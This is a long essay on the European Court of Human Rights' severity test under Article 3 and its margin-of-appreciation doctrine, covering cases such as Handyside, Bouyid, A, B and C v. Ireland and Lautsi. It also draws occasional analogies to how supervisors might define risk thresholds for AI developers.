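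The Grand Chamber overruled that panel by 14 votes to 3 and held that the police had degraded both men. In *Bouyid v. Belgium*, Smet (2015) welcomed the result but called it somewhat surprising after a unanimous decision the other way. The dissenting judges considered the slaps unacceptable but argued that an isolated slap by an exasperated officer, with no serious or lasting effects, did not reach the minimum level of severity (opinion available on Lexploria). They feared that the majority was imposing an "unrealistic standard". The legal scholar Mavronicola, in a case note titled *Bouyid v Belgium*, traces the split to how the judges understood the severity test.

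The majority in Bouyid v. Belgium changed the test for force used on a person who is wholly under the control of state agents. According to *The minimum level of severity test in light of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2024), a note by the Court's registry, judges now ask whether the force was necessary. If the person's own conduct did not make it "strictly necessary", it is degrading, however slight its effects. Severity still matters when the Court decides whether the treatment was also inhuman or amounted to torture. In 2007 the Court found that four hours in handcuffs, without injury or lasting mental effects, fell below the minimum level of severity. In 2020 it found that handcuffing a man on the way to a psychiatric examination was degrading because his conduct had not made it strictly necessary.

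Across these cases the threshold moved towards protecting more people, although some states tried to influence it in 2026. A drafter of AI standards could change the test as the Court did in *Bouyid*. When a company has sole control of a model's weights, for example, the test could be whether it had any need to leave them poorly protected, instead of how many people a thief might kill. The company would then have less reason to argue over a casualty estimate that nobody can check. It could still argue over what was necessary, so the change would help only if someone outside the company made the final decision.

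### What a term covers and what a state may justify

For most Convention rights, the Court first asks whether the complaint falls within the right, and then whether the government had a good enough reason to interfere. If a state fines someone for handing out racist flyers, for example, it has to justify the fine under the right to freedom of expression only if "expression" includes hate speech. Gerards and Senden argue that the margin of appreciation applies only to the second question. The Court has never given a sound reason to think that national authorities are better placed to define a right that all the states share, even though they may know more about local needs.

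Keeping the questions apart also affects who has to persuade whom. The person complaining must show that the right applies, and the government must then defend what it did. Gerards and Senden take an example from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, in which an artist wants to paint at a busy road junction. The state could reasonably stop the artist for the sake of traffic safety. But if it defines "artistic expression" to exclude painting in traffic, it has hidden its justification in the definition, and the artist has to argue against that justification just to show that the right applies.

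Meta's use of "uniquely" in its AI thresholds raised the same problem. The availability of similar help elsewhere may be a reason to release a model, but Meta made it part of the definition of danger. Google DeepMind came closer to separating whether a model is dangerous from whether to release it, because it left competitors' models out of its baseline.

Gerards and Senden criticise the Court for often merging the two questions. In *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights disturbed their sleep. The Court did not decide whether the right to respect for private life covered undisturbed sleep before asking whether the government had struck a fair balance with economic interests. It allowed the government a wide margin and found no breach. Because nobody had defined the residents' interest, it was hard to weigh properly. Merging the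 questions does not always favour the state, however. In *Christine Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (2002), the Court also weighed public against private interests to decide whether a state had a duty to recognise a transsexual person's change of gender, and the applicant won.

A ruling that rests on the details of one case is harder to apply elsewhere. Gerards and Senden warn that other states can point to different details and claim that the ruling does not concern them. They also acknowledge that this approach lets the Court move in small steps and keep the confidence of governments whose cooperation it needs. Steven Greer, whom they quote, thinks it matters little whether one calls the process defining a right or balancing it, but he too leaves states "no scope for genuine domestic discretion" over what the rights mean.

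The Court does not always keep to that principle. In *Vo v. France* (2004) it left each state to decide when the right to life begins, because opinion across Europe was divided. Gerards and Senden regard the case as probably unique, but they find that the Court often gives states a margin over definitions when the complaint is that they failed to act, as in *Hatton*. Their argument leaves out absolute rights such as Article 3, where there is no separate question of justification. Since *Bouyid*, the Court has considered whether force was necessary, which is normally a question of justification, when deciding what counts as degrading. It has kept this narrow, since only the person's own conduct can make the force necessary.

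### Applying the distinction to developers

The argument is that a promise several parties make in general terms loses much of its force if each party decides what the terms cover, so the definition should come from the shared text or a supervisor. The party that knows the facts of a case best may still deserve some room to judge how the definition applies to them, subject to review. Like the Convention states, AI developers bound by a shared standard have made the same general promise, and each knows the facts of its own case best. A developer may therefore have latitude in judging whether its model poses a severe risk, but none in deciding what "severe" means.

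It is less clear who should set thresholds. The Court sets the severity threshold in Article 3 itself, which suggests that AI thresholds also belong in the legal definition, but California lets each company set its own. There is a case for this, because working out which capabilities could lead to 50 deaths takes technical knowledge of models. However, a company that sets its threshold high enough can make the legal definition irrelevant to most of its decisions.

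The weakest premise is that a supervisor of AI developers could define severity case by case, as the Court does. The Court can leave the term open because victims keep bringing it cases. In 1978 it declined to investigate further places of detention in Northern Ireland, partly because anyone mistreated there could bring their own complaint. The Court also had evidence of injuries from the Commission, which had heard a hundred witnesses and studied medical reports. The Court required proof "beyond reasonable doubt".

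A severe risk from an AI model has no victims until the harm occurs, and that harm could be enormous. People whom a company has exposed to a small chance of a pandemic will probably never know, and would struggle to prove it to that standard. Someone other than a victim could bring the case, as Ireland did, but a rival company or a foreign government can rarely see a developer's internal tests. The Court took 37 years to get from its ruling on the five techniques to its ruling on the slaps in Brussels. A supervisor of AI developers would need to define "severe" largely in advance, or build up its cases from test results, near misses and incidents too small to meet the definition.

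## The margin of appreciation: how the Court decides how far to defer

A government cannot justify ill-treatment severe enough to breach Article 3, but most other Convention rights allow exceptions. A state may restrict free expression, private life or religious practice if it has a good enough reason, and the European Court of Human Rights then decides how strictly to check that reason. The margin of appreciation is the room the Court leaves the state to judge for itself whether the reason is good enough.

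*The Margin of Appreciation in the ECtHR's Case Law* (Lemmens, 2018) traces the phrase to French administrative law, where officials have wide discretion and judges intervene only against a manifest error. The Convention bodies first used the idea in the 1950s, when Greece complained about emergency measures in Cyprus, then a British colony. The Court developed it into a general doctrine in 1976, in a case about a book for schoolchildren.

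### The Little Red Schoolbook

*The Little Red Schoolbook*, by two Danish authors, gave children blunt advice about lessons, teachers and school rules, and had 26 pages on sex. It came out in Denmark in 1969 and then in translation across much of western Europe. Richard Handyside, a London publisher, bought the British rights. He priced the book at 30 pence and intended it for readers aged twelve and over.

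The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976) recounts that police searched Handyside's premises on 31 March 1971, the day before publication, and seized 1,069 copies of the book. They took another 139 the next day but missed about 18,800 of the 20,000 he had printed. A magistrates' court convicted him of possessing obscene books for gain and fined him £50. On appeal, a London court heard sixteen expert witnesses, who disagreed sharply. It praised parts of the book, including the advice on contraception and venereal disease, but concluded that the whole would tend to "deprave and corrupt" a significant proportion of the children likely to read it. One passage, for example, told them not to feel guilty about things like smoking cannabis just because adults might disapprove, without mentioning there that it was illegal. The authorities destroyed the copies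 they had seized.

Handyside complained that the United Kingdom had violated his freedom of expression, which Article 10 protects. The Court examined his complaint in an order it still follows. It first asked whether the state had interfered with a protected right, and the government did not deny that it had. The Court then asked whether the interference had a basis in law and a legitimate aim. The Obscene Publications Acts provided the legal basis. The aim was the protection of morals, which Article 10 lists among the aims that can justify a restriction.

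Handyside argued that protecting morals was a pretext for silencing a small publisher with unpopular politics. The Court accepted that newspaper articles and members of parliament had some influence on the decision to prosecute him. But the British authorities later let a revised edition circulate freely, even though it toned down only the passages on sex and kept the attacks on adult authority. They would have been unlikely to allow this if their aim had been to suppress his politics.

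The Court decides most such cases on the third question, whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". It read "necessary" as weaker than "indispensable" but stricter than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". A restriction has to meet a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to its aim.

The judges first had to decide how much of the question they could settle themselves. The government wanted them to check only that the English courts had acted reasonably, in good faith and within their margin of appreciation. Most members of the European Commission of Human Rights agreed. A minority wanted the Court to assess the book directly against the Convention rather than review the English judgment.

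The Court began from the principle that states have the first responsibility for protecting Convention rights and that its own role is subsidiary. Views on morals differed from country to country and were changing fast, so the Court could find no uniform European conception of them. Because national authorities had "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", they were in principle better placed than an international judge to decide what morals required and whether a particular penalty was needed to protect them. The Court therefore allowed a margin of appreciation to both the parliament that made the law and the courts that applied it.

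The last step was the Court's own supervision, which it said "goes hand in hand" with the margin. The Court would examine the book, the evidence and the arguments to decide whether the reasons for the penalty were "relevant and sufficient", but it would not retry the case in place of the English judges. The book was cheap, easy to read and written for adolescents, so the English judges were "entitled" to think that it would harm many of its readers.

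Handyside pointed out that the book circulated freely in most other member states. The Court replied that Article 10 permits restrictions without requiring them, so other countries' tolerance of the book did not prove the United Kingdom wrong. He also pointed to the hard-core pornography on open sale in Britain, but the Court saw no evidence that it was aimed at children to the same extent as the book. The Court found no violation, by thirteen votes to one.

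Judge Mosler, dissenting, accepted everything the majority had written about the margin. He objected that the police had stopped fewer than one copy in ten and that, as far as the file showed, nobody had tried to stop the rest. He reasoned that such measures could not protect children from the book and so were not necessary for that purpose. His opinion separates two judgements that the majority had left largely to the English courts: what might corrupt a British child in 1971, and whether seizing so few copies could protect children. Local knowledge helps with the first much more than with the second.

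British attitudes did change. An uncensored edition finally came out in the United Kingdom in 2014, according to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*.

### A narrower margin in the thalidomide case

In 1979 the European Court of Human Rights followed the same steps in reviewing another British restriction on publishing and reached the opposite result. Distillers, a drinks company with a pharmaceutical business, had sold the sedative thalidomide in Britain between 1958 and 1961. About 450 children of women who took it during pregnancy were born with severe deformities. In 1971 the company still faced 389 claims that had not been settled or tried.

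In September 1972 *The Sunday Times* criticised the settlement on offer and announced a further article on how the tragedy had happened. The Attorney-General obtained an injunction against that article on the ground that publishing it would be contempt of court. The Court of Appeal lifted the ban, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored it in 1973. Its judges feared that the article would lead the public to decide whether Distillers had been negligent before a court did.

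The ban had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, this time maintaining the authority of the judiciary. But the Court held that a state's margin varies with the aim. The Court called the authority of the courts a "far more objective notion" than morals. The member states' laws and practices on the subject had much in common, and the Convention had its own article on fair trials. The margin was therefore narrower and the Court's supervision more extensive. The Court again rejected the idea that a state has done enough if it acts reasonably, carefully and in good faith.

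The judges then examined the reasons for the ban themselves. The draft article was moderate in tone, summarised the case for and against Distillers, and ended by conceding that there was "no neat set of answers". By the time the House of Lords ruled, Parliament had debated the affair and a national campaign was under way, so one more article would have put little extra pressure on the company. Settlement talks had gone on for years without a trial. The English courts had also lifted the ban in 1976, while some of the claims were still open, which made the judges wonder whether it had ever been necessary. The families also had a vital interest in knowing the facts. The Court found a violation by eleven votes to nine.

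The nine dissenters denied that the authority of the judiciary was the more objective notion. They argued that courts and their procedures differ a great deal between countries, and that contempt of court was peculiar to the common-law tradition. Britain had proposed this exception to free expression when the states were drafting the Convention, with its own law of contempt in mind. The dissenters would have asked only whether the House of Lords was "entitled to think" that the article would prejudice the pending cases, as the Court had asked about the English judges in *Handyside*, and on that test they would have upheld the ban. Both sides considered the same article and the same lawsuits, so the width of the margin probably decided the case.

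Parliament responded with the Contempt of Court Act 1981. According to EachOther's summary, the new test lets a court stop a publication only where justice would be "seriously impeded or prejudiced".

### What else affects the width

Lemmens notes that the Court often does not state how wide a margin it is allowing, so readers may have to infer it from how closely the judges examined the state's reasons. The restriction's aim explains much of the difference between *Handyside* and the thalidomide case, but the Court also considers other factors, and they can conflict.

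One factor is how much the right matters to the person who holds it. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the government defended a law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland. The law was partly meant to protect morals, as in *Handyside*. But it interfered with the most intimate part of private life, so the Court demanded particularly serious reasons and found a violation. The Court may therefore allow a narrower margin when the right matters a great deal, even if the law's aim usually brings a wide one.

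Another factor is the complexity of the decision, whether technical or social. The Court allowed a wide margin for this reason in *Hatton*, the case about night flights at Heathrow. Lemmens gives a more divisive example, *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), a challenge to the French ban on covering the face in public. The Court gave "special weight" to the national policy-maker on a general policy about which people in a democracy may reasonably differ, and found no violation.

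Lemmens also finds that states usually have some leeway when the Convention requires them to act, since there may be several ways to do so, and when two rights conflict, such as one person's privacy and another's freedom of expression. He cites the legal scholar Stijn Smet, who argues that granting a margin in such cases does not settle how wide it should be.

National security tends to widen the margin, partly because governments must act quickly on information that they cannot easily share. In its 1978 judgment on the five interrogation techniques, the Court gave the United Kingdom a wide margin to decide whether violence in Northern Ireland amounted to a public emergency and whether it needed to detain people without trial, but no such margin over inhuman treatment. Governments can also lose national security arguments about rights that allow exceptions, as the United Kingdom did in *Smith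 and Grady v. United Kingdom* (1999) when it defended a ban on gay people in the armed forces.

### European consensus and the Irish abortion case

The remaining factor is European consensus, the degree to which member states already follow the same practice. The judges compare national laws and often look at international agreements as well. A clear trend can be enough, even without unanimity. The margin tends to be wide where states differ widely, as they did over morals in 1976, and to narrow where most of them agree. A state that departs from a common practice then has to give a stronger justification.

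The Court has mostly used this method to extend protection as European practice changed, but it has not always waited for a consensus. In 2002, it ruled for Christine Goodwin over the United Kingdom's refusal to recognise her change of gender. Although European states had no common approach, the Court denied the United Kingdom a wide margin because there was an international trend towards recognition.

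In *A, B and C v. Ireland*, three women who had travelled abroad for abortions challenged Ireland's abortion law, then one of the strictest in Europe, which allowed abortion only if the pregnancy endangered the woman's life. The first two had wanted abortions for reasons of health or well-being. The third feared that her pregnancy threatened her life, and complained that Ireland had no procedure for finding out whether she qualified.

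In the European Court of Human Rights case *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the women challenging Ireland's law compared abortion laws in the 47 states then in the Convention system. By their count, 42 allowed abortion when a woman's health was at risk, and 31 allowed it on request in the first three months. They put Ireland in a group of four with highly restrictive criminal laws, alongside Malta, San Marino and Andorra.

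The Irish government answered that the states had reached no consensus on when life begins, and that the Court had already left that question to each of them in *Vo v. France*. It argued that if states could differ over whether the unborn deserved protection, they could also differ over the limits on abortion. It added that laws passed in most countries did not become binding on the rest at some "tipping point".

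Much therefore depended on which question the judges used to compare states. European states were divided on when life begins, but they largely agreed that a woman should be able to end a pregnancy that threatens her health.

The blog post *European Court of Human Rights Ruling* (2010) reports that the Court accepted there was a consensus "amongst a substantial majority" of states in favour of wider access than Ireland allowed. The Court still gave Ireland a broad margin because of the "acute sensitivity" of the moral issues, according to its summary on Lexploria. In a passage that Lemmens quotes, the judges reasoned that the consensus could not be decisive.

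Two considerations then led the Court to defer to the state. The prohibition rested on what the Court called the "profound moral views" of the Irish people, who had voted on the issue in referendums, and women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion. Strasbourg Observers (2010) explained that the majority applied the broad margin to the combination of a ban at home and freedom to travel, which was what the first two women were complaining about.

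The pseudonymous blogger Dissent (2010), in *ECHR rules on abortion rights in Ireland*, reproduced the votes from the Court's press release. The judges found no violation for the first two women by eleven votes to six, but unanimously found one for the third. Ireland had a wide margin in deciding when to allow abortion, but it still had to give the third woman a way to find out whether she qualified for one.

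The six dissenters thought that the consensus was strong and should have narrowed the margin. In the opinion on Lexploria, they wrote that this was "one of the rare times" the Court had held that such a consensus did not do so. Strasbourg Observers (2011) quoted a stronger passage, which describes the ruling as the first in which the Court disregarded a European consensus because of "profound moral views". Governments had previously tried to invoke a national consensus against the European one, without success.

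Consensus still matters after this case, since the majority explained why it was not enough. But a state can now argue that its own people's convictions outweigh its neighbours' practice. *European Court of Human Rights Ruling* defends the margin as a "wise concept", provided that it does not give a state an "effective veto" over individual rights.

### Approving a choice and declining to judge it

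When the Court rules that a state acted within its margin, it may have concluded that the state's choice complies with the Convention, or that someone else should decide. Lemmens takes up the legal scholar George Letsas's distinction between these two meanings.

Letsas's *substantive* concept of the margin concerns the relationship between individual freedoms and collective goals. When the Court uses the term in this sense, it has weighed the restriction and found it justified, so the applicant had no right to what they were asking for. His *structural* concept concerns the relationship between the Court and national authorities. In this sense, the margin is a reason for the Court not to review a decision fully, because the authorities are better placed to make it. Letsas applies the structural concept to cases in which the member states disagree and to politically sensitive cases such as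 emergencies.

Another legal scholar, Oddný Mjöll Arnardóttir, agrees that the margin has two functions but divides them differently. She finds it hard to see a difference in kind between the morally sensitive cases and the ordinary ones, because the Court balances interests in both. She therefore looks at the type of reason the judges give. The *systemic* element of the margin covers reasons about who should decide, such as a parliament's democratic mandate, its knowledge of local conditions and the care a national court took with the case. The *normative* element covers reasons about the decision itself, such as the importance of the right or the harm the restriction does.

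Most judgments mix systemic and normative reasons. In *Handyside*, the English judges' closeness to British life was a systemic reason for accepting their decision, and the age of the book's readers was a normative one. In *A, B and C*, Ireland's referendums bore on who should decide, while the freedom to travel bore on how heavy a burden the law imposed. Lemmens agrees that the two dimensions often overlap and that a case may not fit neatly into either.

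On Arnardóttir's account, however, only systemic reasons can lead the Court to defer completely. For instance, the Court generally leaves the facts and the interpretation of national law to national courts, because it is not a further court of appeal.

In *Handyside*, the European Court of Human Rights applied both kinds of review to the same police seizure. Handyside complained that the seizure of his books violated his right to property as well as his freedom of expression. On expression, the Court examined the reasons for the seizure and found them good enough. On property, it read the Convention as making states the "sole judges" of whether controlling the use of his books was necessary, so it checked only that the temporary seizure was lawful and had a proper purpose. The Court has since become stricter about property and now looks for a fair balance there too.

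If the Court approves a restriction on its merits, other states bound by the same rule have some reason to think that they may adopt it too. But the Court hasn't approved a restriction when it declines to judge it, and the national parliament and courts still have to ask whether the restriction respects the right. A government that presents such a ruling as proof that it behaved well is claiming more than the Court decided.

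The two kinds of ruling are also open to different challenges. Handyside could have challenged a ruling on the merits with evidence that the book did children no harm. To challenge the Court's deference, he would have needed evidence that the English courts were biased, careless or ignorant of the conditions they were supposed to know. Deference of this kind depends on a claim about the decision-maker, which can be false in a particular case even if it is true in general.

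### A checklist of the factors

- **Importance of the right:** The margin narrows when a restriction affects an intimate part of a person's life.
- **Aim pursued:** It is wider for aims that depend on local values, such as protecting morals, and narrower for more objective ones, such as maintaining the authority of the courts.
- **European consensus:** Agreement among the member states narrows it and disagreement widens it, but strong national convictions may outweigh agreement elsewhere.
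- **Technical or social complexity:** It widens for difficult policy choices on which people may reasonably differ.
- **National security:** It widens in emergencies and for security measures, although the importance of the right can narrow it again.

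## Objections to the margin of appreciation and the replies

The European Court of Human Rights has never fixed how much weight each factor carries when it sets the margin of appreciation. In *S.A.S. v. France*, it upheld the French ban on covering the face in public. Only two of the 47 member states, France and Belgium, had such a ban, so a lawyer who counted national laws would have predicted the opposite result. The Court nevertheless found no European consensus against a ban, according to McGoldrick's *Affording States a Margin of Appreciation*. It reasoned that other states had debated a ban and that in some the question probably never came up, because few women there wore a full-face veil.

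### Unpredictability

The British barrister Lord Lester made the best-known version of this complaint in the 1990s. He called the margin "as slippery and elusive as an eel" and accused the Court of using it as "a substitute for coherent legal analysis". Wiśniewski quotes the passage in *On the Theory of the Margin of Appreciation Doctrine*. Lester assumes that a right protects people only if they and their governments can tell roughly what it requires before a case reaches court. The width of the margin often decides the case, yet the judges seldom explain how they set it. So people can't tell what their rights require, and a judge can use the margin to reach almost any result.

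Some of the Court's judges have made a similar complaint. *Evans v. United Kingdom* (2007) concerned a woman who wanted to use frozen embryos after her former partner had withdrawn his consent. Four dissenting judges warned against treating the margin as a "merely pragmatic substitute for a thought-out approach".

Defenders reply that much of the uncertainty comes from the Convention itself. Yuval Shany argued in *Toward a general margin of appreciation doctrine in International Law?* (2005) that international courts in general, not only the one in Strasbourg, should review national decisions with restraint and flexibility. Ajevski (2014), in *Unstable Identities*, associates Shany with the view that a court should leave a state's interpretation alone if it falls within a "zone of legality". A phrase like "necessary in a democratic society" has several defensible readings, and neither judges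 nor national officials have a method for finding the correct one. Abolishing the margin would replace the state's best guess with the judges' without removing the uncertainty.

McGoldrick adds that the margin can make the law easier to predict, because it allows the Court to tell a state how close it is to a violation. From 1986 the Court accepted the United Kingdom's refusal to recognise transsexual people's change of gender, but it warned the government to keep up with scientific research and review the law. The Court ruled against the United Kingdom in *Christine Goodwin* in 2002. A bare finding of "no violation" in the earlier cases would have given the government less notice.

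In *S.A.S.*, however, the difficulty lay in the Court's own test for consensus, not in the vagueness of the Convention. Follesdal's *In defense of deference* (2021) supports the margin but describes calling it a doctrine at all as "unduly charitable". His main advice to the Court is to make its rules and conditions more precise.

### Relativism

*Z v. Finland* concerned a woman whose husband faced charges of sexual assault. The Finnish authorities wanted to know when he had learned that he was HIV-positive, because this could raise some of the charges to attempted manslaughter. They ordered his wife's doctors to testify, seized her medical records and planned to open the file to the public after ten years. The European Court accepted the orders and the seizure, but found that ten years was too short a time to keep the file confidential.

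De Meyer (1997), in *Case of Z v. Finland Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge De Meyer*, wrote that it was "high time" for the Court to banish the margin from its reasoning. In his view, human rights mark a boundary that no state may cross. If each state decides where that boundary lies, people will have least protection where their government wants to give least. The Court must therefore set the same boundary for everyone. De Meyer accepted discretion elsewhere, such as when a criminal court chooses a sentence within the range set by the legislature.

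He also complained that the phrase was pointless because it meant only that states may do anything the Court does not consider incompatible with human rights. But if that is all it means, the Court has not handed any decision to the states, and relativism is a danger only when judges let a state's view replace their own. McGoldrick insists that judges should not do this. On his account, a restriction within the margin is no violation, rather than a violation that the Court excuses. He and Wiśniewski also argue that universal rights do not need uniform rules. Two countries can protect medical privacy through different laws and both comply with the Convention.

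Andrew Legg's 2012 book on the margin, which Ajevski cites, explains how a judge can give weight to a state's view without treating the right as relative. The explanation relies on second-order reasons. Like Arnardóttir's systemic reasons, these concern how far to trust someone else's answer, not the question itself. A patient can accept a specialist's diagnosis for a second-order reason without concluding that the truth about the illness varies from doctor to doctor.

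*The margin of appreciation doctrine* acknowledges the drawback more openly. It describes the margin partly as "underenforcement", which means that the Court deliberately stops short of enforcing a right to its full extent because of the limits of its own role and competence. If so, some people whose rights a state has violated will lose in Strasbourg. National courts can sometimes help them, but not in countries where those courts are weak. For example, the European Court accepted the British ban on assisted suicide in 2002, but in 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts could still decide whether the ban was compatible with the right to private life.

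Wiśniewski finds the charge of relativism harder to rebut than the charge that the margin contradicts universality. He suggests that states could differ at the edges of a right but not over its essence. The Court would then have to define the essence of each right, which is close to what De Meyer wanted it to do.

### People without a voice

Eyal Benvenisti's *Margin of appreciation, consensus, and universal standards* (1999) challenges the democratic argument for deference, which assumes that a state's political process takes account of everyone its decisions affect. That assumption fails for minorities who are always outvoted and for foreigners, who have no vote. If the Court defers in cases involving these groups, it leaves their protection to the majority that harmed them.

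Benvenisti has a related objection to consensus. If the Court raises a standard only after most states have raised theirs, governments that neglect the same group can keep the standard low by doing nothing, even if they don't coordinate.

Follesdal largely accepts the first objection and therefore argues that the Court should grant a margin only where national bodies are at least as well suited as the Court to decide whether there has been a breach. This condition rules out a margin for the rights that democracy needs, such as press freedom, and for certain vital interests of vulnerable minorities.

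The Court's practice partly fits this condition. Hungary barred everyone under partial guardianship from voting, so the people affected had lost their say in the decision. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the Court accepted that legislatures generally have a wide margin over voting rules, but it required very weighty reasons for restricting the rights of a vulnerable group and found a violation. The Court has also protected small groups in economic policy, where the margin is usually wide. An Icelandic pension fund in financial difficulty stopped paying 54 disabled people altogether, while most of its 689 disability pensioners kept their full benefits. *The margin of appreciation doctrine* notes that the Court unanimously found a violation in 2004.

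*S.A.S.* fits less well, because the Court gave France a wide margin even though women who wear full-face veils are a small minority there. McGoldrick also concedes that the democratic argument is weaker when a state acts abroad, since the people it affects there cannot hold it to account. AI developers raise a similar problem, because their models could harm people who have no say in the developers' decisions.

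The case law gives mixed support to Benvenisti's worry about consensus. In *Goodwin* the Court avoided the problem by relying on the trend outside Europe, in countries such as Singapore, Canada and South Africa. But in *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010) it noted a rapidly growing trend towards legal recognition of same-sex couples and still gave Austria a margin over when to change its law, because most states had not yet granted it. Follesdal concludes that protecting a right cannot require consensus, since that would leave the Court too vulnerable to biased majorities.

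### Counting states

George Letsas objects to the use of consensus even if no state is biased. He argues that a human right protects a person against other people's preferences. A count of national laws shows what governments and voters prefer, so it is not evidence of what the right requires. If 45 states misunderstand a right, the 46th is not wrong just because it disagrees with them.

A possible reply is to treat the states as jurors and apply the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem concerns votes between two answers, one of which is correct. If the voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one voter. If each of 47 states had a 60 per cent chance of reading a right correctly, the majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time, so a consensus would be good evidence of what the right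 requires.

Follesdal rejects this reply because states look to one another when they make law. If 46 of them copied the 47th, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time. He adds that a human right usually permits several arrangements, so there may be no single correct answer. Under the same theorem, if prejudice against a group lowered each state's chance of being right to 40 per cent, the majority would be right only about 8 per cent of the time. The jury argument is therefore weakest in the cases that worried Benvenisti.

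Shai Dothan's *Judicial Deference Allows European Consensus to Emerge* uses the problem of copying to defend the margin. If the Court leaves states room to experiment, they have more reason to make policy independently, so any later agreement among them is better evidence.

Follesdal gives consensus the smaller role of helping judges discover groups they have overlooked. When several states change their laws on children born outside marriage, for example, the Court should look at the arguments that persuaded them. A few states with very strong reasons might be enough. This comes close to conceding Letsas's point, because the Court would rely on the states' arguments rather than their number.

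McGoldrick's defence is more practical. The Court depends on national governments and courts to carry out its judgments, and they are more likely to do so if those judgments keep up with changes in European society without going far beyond them. Otherwise, a system that rests on the consent of states might not survive. Letsas could accept this as a reason for the Court to time its judgments carefully, but it is not a reason to believe that the right itself requires less.

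### Crucifixes in Italian classrooms

*Lautsi v. Italy* raised all of these objections. Soile Lautsi's two sons attended a state school near Padua with a crucifix in every classroom. She wanted them to have a secular education, and the Convention requires states to respect parents' convictions in teaching. A panel of seven judges unanimously found a violation in 2009, but the Grand Chamber found none in 2011, by fifteen votes to two.

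The Grand Chamber held that Italy had a margin to decide whether to continue the tradition, partly because European states had no consensus on religious symbols in state schools. It also called the crucifix an "essentially passive symbol", saw no evidence that it influenced pupils, and noted that Italian schools were open to other religions.

The reversal supports Lester, since nobody could have predicted both rulings from the same facts. McGoldrick thinks the rulings may differ because each group of judges framed the issue differently. Framing has mattered in other cases on religion, such as *Şahin v. Turkey*, which concerned a ban on headscarves at a university. The Court found no common European view of religion's place in society, although nearly all states let adult women wear religious clothing at university. *European Consensus between Strategy and Principle* (2021) argues more generally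 that consensus is not the objective benchmark many take it to be.

De Meyer's charge of relativism is harder to apply to *Lautsi*, because the majority gave its own reasons for thinking that a crucifix on a wall did not indoctrinate children. If those reasons were good enough, the margin added little, which supports his other complaint, that the phrase "margin of appreciation" is pointless.

Benvenisti's objection fits better, because the family belonged to a non-religious minority in a mostly Catholic country. The democratic argument for deference was also weak, since the rule came from royal decrees of the 1920s, when Mussolini was in power, not from a law that an elected parliament had debated. Judge Malinverni made this point in his dissent. Judge Spielmann's *Allowing the Right Margin* quotes the dissent on the margin of appreciation, which Malinverni thought useful but in need of careful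 handling.

The majority's use of consensus illustrates Letsas's objection. Most member states had no specific rule on religious symbols in schools, so counting their laws revealed little about what they thought the right required. But the highest courts of Germany and Switzerland had ruled against compulsory crucifixes. Under Follesdal's approach, the judges would have examined the reasoning in those rulings, though it might not have persuaded them.

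### What clearer criteria could fix

Wiśniewski distinguishes radical critics, who want to abandon the margin, from moderates, who want the Court to state its criteria, and counts Lester among the radicals. But Lester objected that the doctrine was "standardless", and that objection would be much weaker if the Court published standards and kept to them. De Meyer's main objection would still apply, because it is to any deference over what is acceptable, however well the judges explain it.

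Benvenisti's objection applies only where the deciding body ignores people its decisions affect. The Court can write that exception into its criteria, as Follesdal proposes. Letsas's objection rules out consensus as a criterion altogether, and defining "consensus" more exactly would not answer it. A court could still defer because national authorities know more about local conditions.

Ajevski gives a reason to doubt that the judges could agree on criteria. Some people see the Court as an international body that should intrude on sovereign states as little as possible. Others see it as something like a constitutional court, which should check whether national authorities struck the right balance between individual and public interests. Both groups may want to grant a margin, but for incompatible reasons, so they will disagree about when it should be wide.

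Drafters of an AI standard could answer Lester's objection by listing in advance the grounds on which a supervisor will accept a developer's judgement. Including common industry practice on that list would be risky, because most developers might leave the same danger out of their safety frameworks, and their agreement would not make it less severe.

### Human rights bodies that do without the margin

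The UN Human Rights Committee is a group of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 160 member states. In General Comment 34 (2011), its guidance on free expression, the Committee rejected the margin of appreciation for deciding how far that freedom extends. It said a state must demonstrate exactly what threat led it to restrict expression.

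The Committee has sometimes deferred to states in practice. In 1982 it allowed Finland "a certain margin of discretion" over public morals. In a later case about the Sami people's way of life, it rejected the margin by name but accepted that Finland could permit economic activity with a limited impact on them. Shany's *All Roads Lead to Strasbourg* (2017) explores whether the Committee uses substitutes for the margin. If it does, any international body that judges states may need some parts of the doctrine.

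The European Court and the Committee reached different results in similar cases against France. Mann Singh, a Sikh, complained to the Court that he had to remove his turban for his driving licence photograph. In 2008 the Court held that the details of identity checks fell within France's margin of appreciation, and it rejected the complaint without asking the government to respond. In 2013 the Committee considered his passport photograph and unanimously found a violation. It said France had not explained why a turban that left his face visible would make him harder to identify, given that he always wore one.

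McGoldrick acknowledges that the margin may have lowered the standard in Strasbourg, but the Committee may also have judged the facts differently or applied a stricter test of proportionality. Singh maintained that no other EU country required bareheaded passport photographs. If so, the European Court might have used its own method to rule against France, by treating the practice elsewhere as a consensus. McGoldrick also criticises the Committee for explaining so little of its disagreement with the Court, so rejecting the margin does not guarantee the clear reasoning that Lester wanted.

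The two bodies also disagreed over a French law against conspicuous religious symbols in state schools. The European Court rejected complaints from Sikh and Muslim pupils in 2009, but in 2013 the Committee found that France had violated the rights of Bikramjit Singh, a pupil expelled for wearing a small under-turban. The Committee saw no compelling evidence that he threatened other pupils or order at the school. McGoldrick thinks this test is too individualistic, because France was worried about the combined effect of many pupils wearing religious symbols and could almost never prove that one pupil was dangerous.

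The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which supervises a similar convention in the Americas, referred to "a certain margin of appreciation" in a 1984 opinion but has made little use of the idea since. Nash Rojas (2018), in *La doctrina del margen de apreciación y su nula recepción*, finds that its case law has not adopted the doctrine at all. In 2012 Costa Rica defended a ban on in vitro fertilisation by arguing that states in the region had reached no consensus. The Court ruled against the ban and did not consider it "pertinent" to decide whether Costa Rica had a margin. The same year it ruled for Karen Atala Riffo, a Chilean mother who had lost custody of her three daughters after she began living with a woman. It held that a lack of consensus on the rights of sexual minorities was not a valid reason to restrict those rights, a view close to Letsas's.

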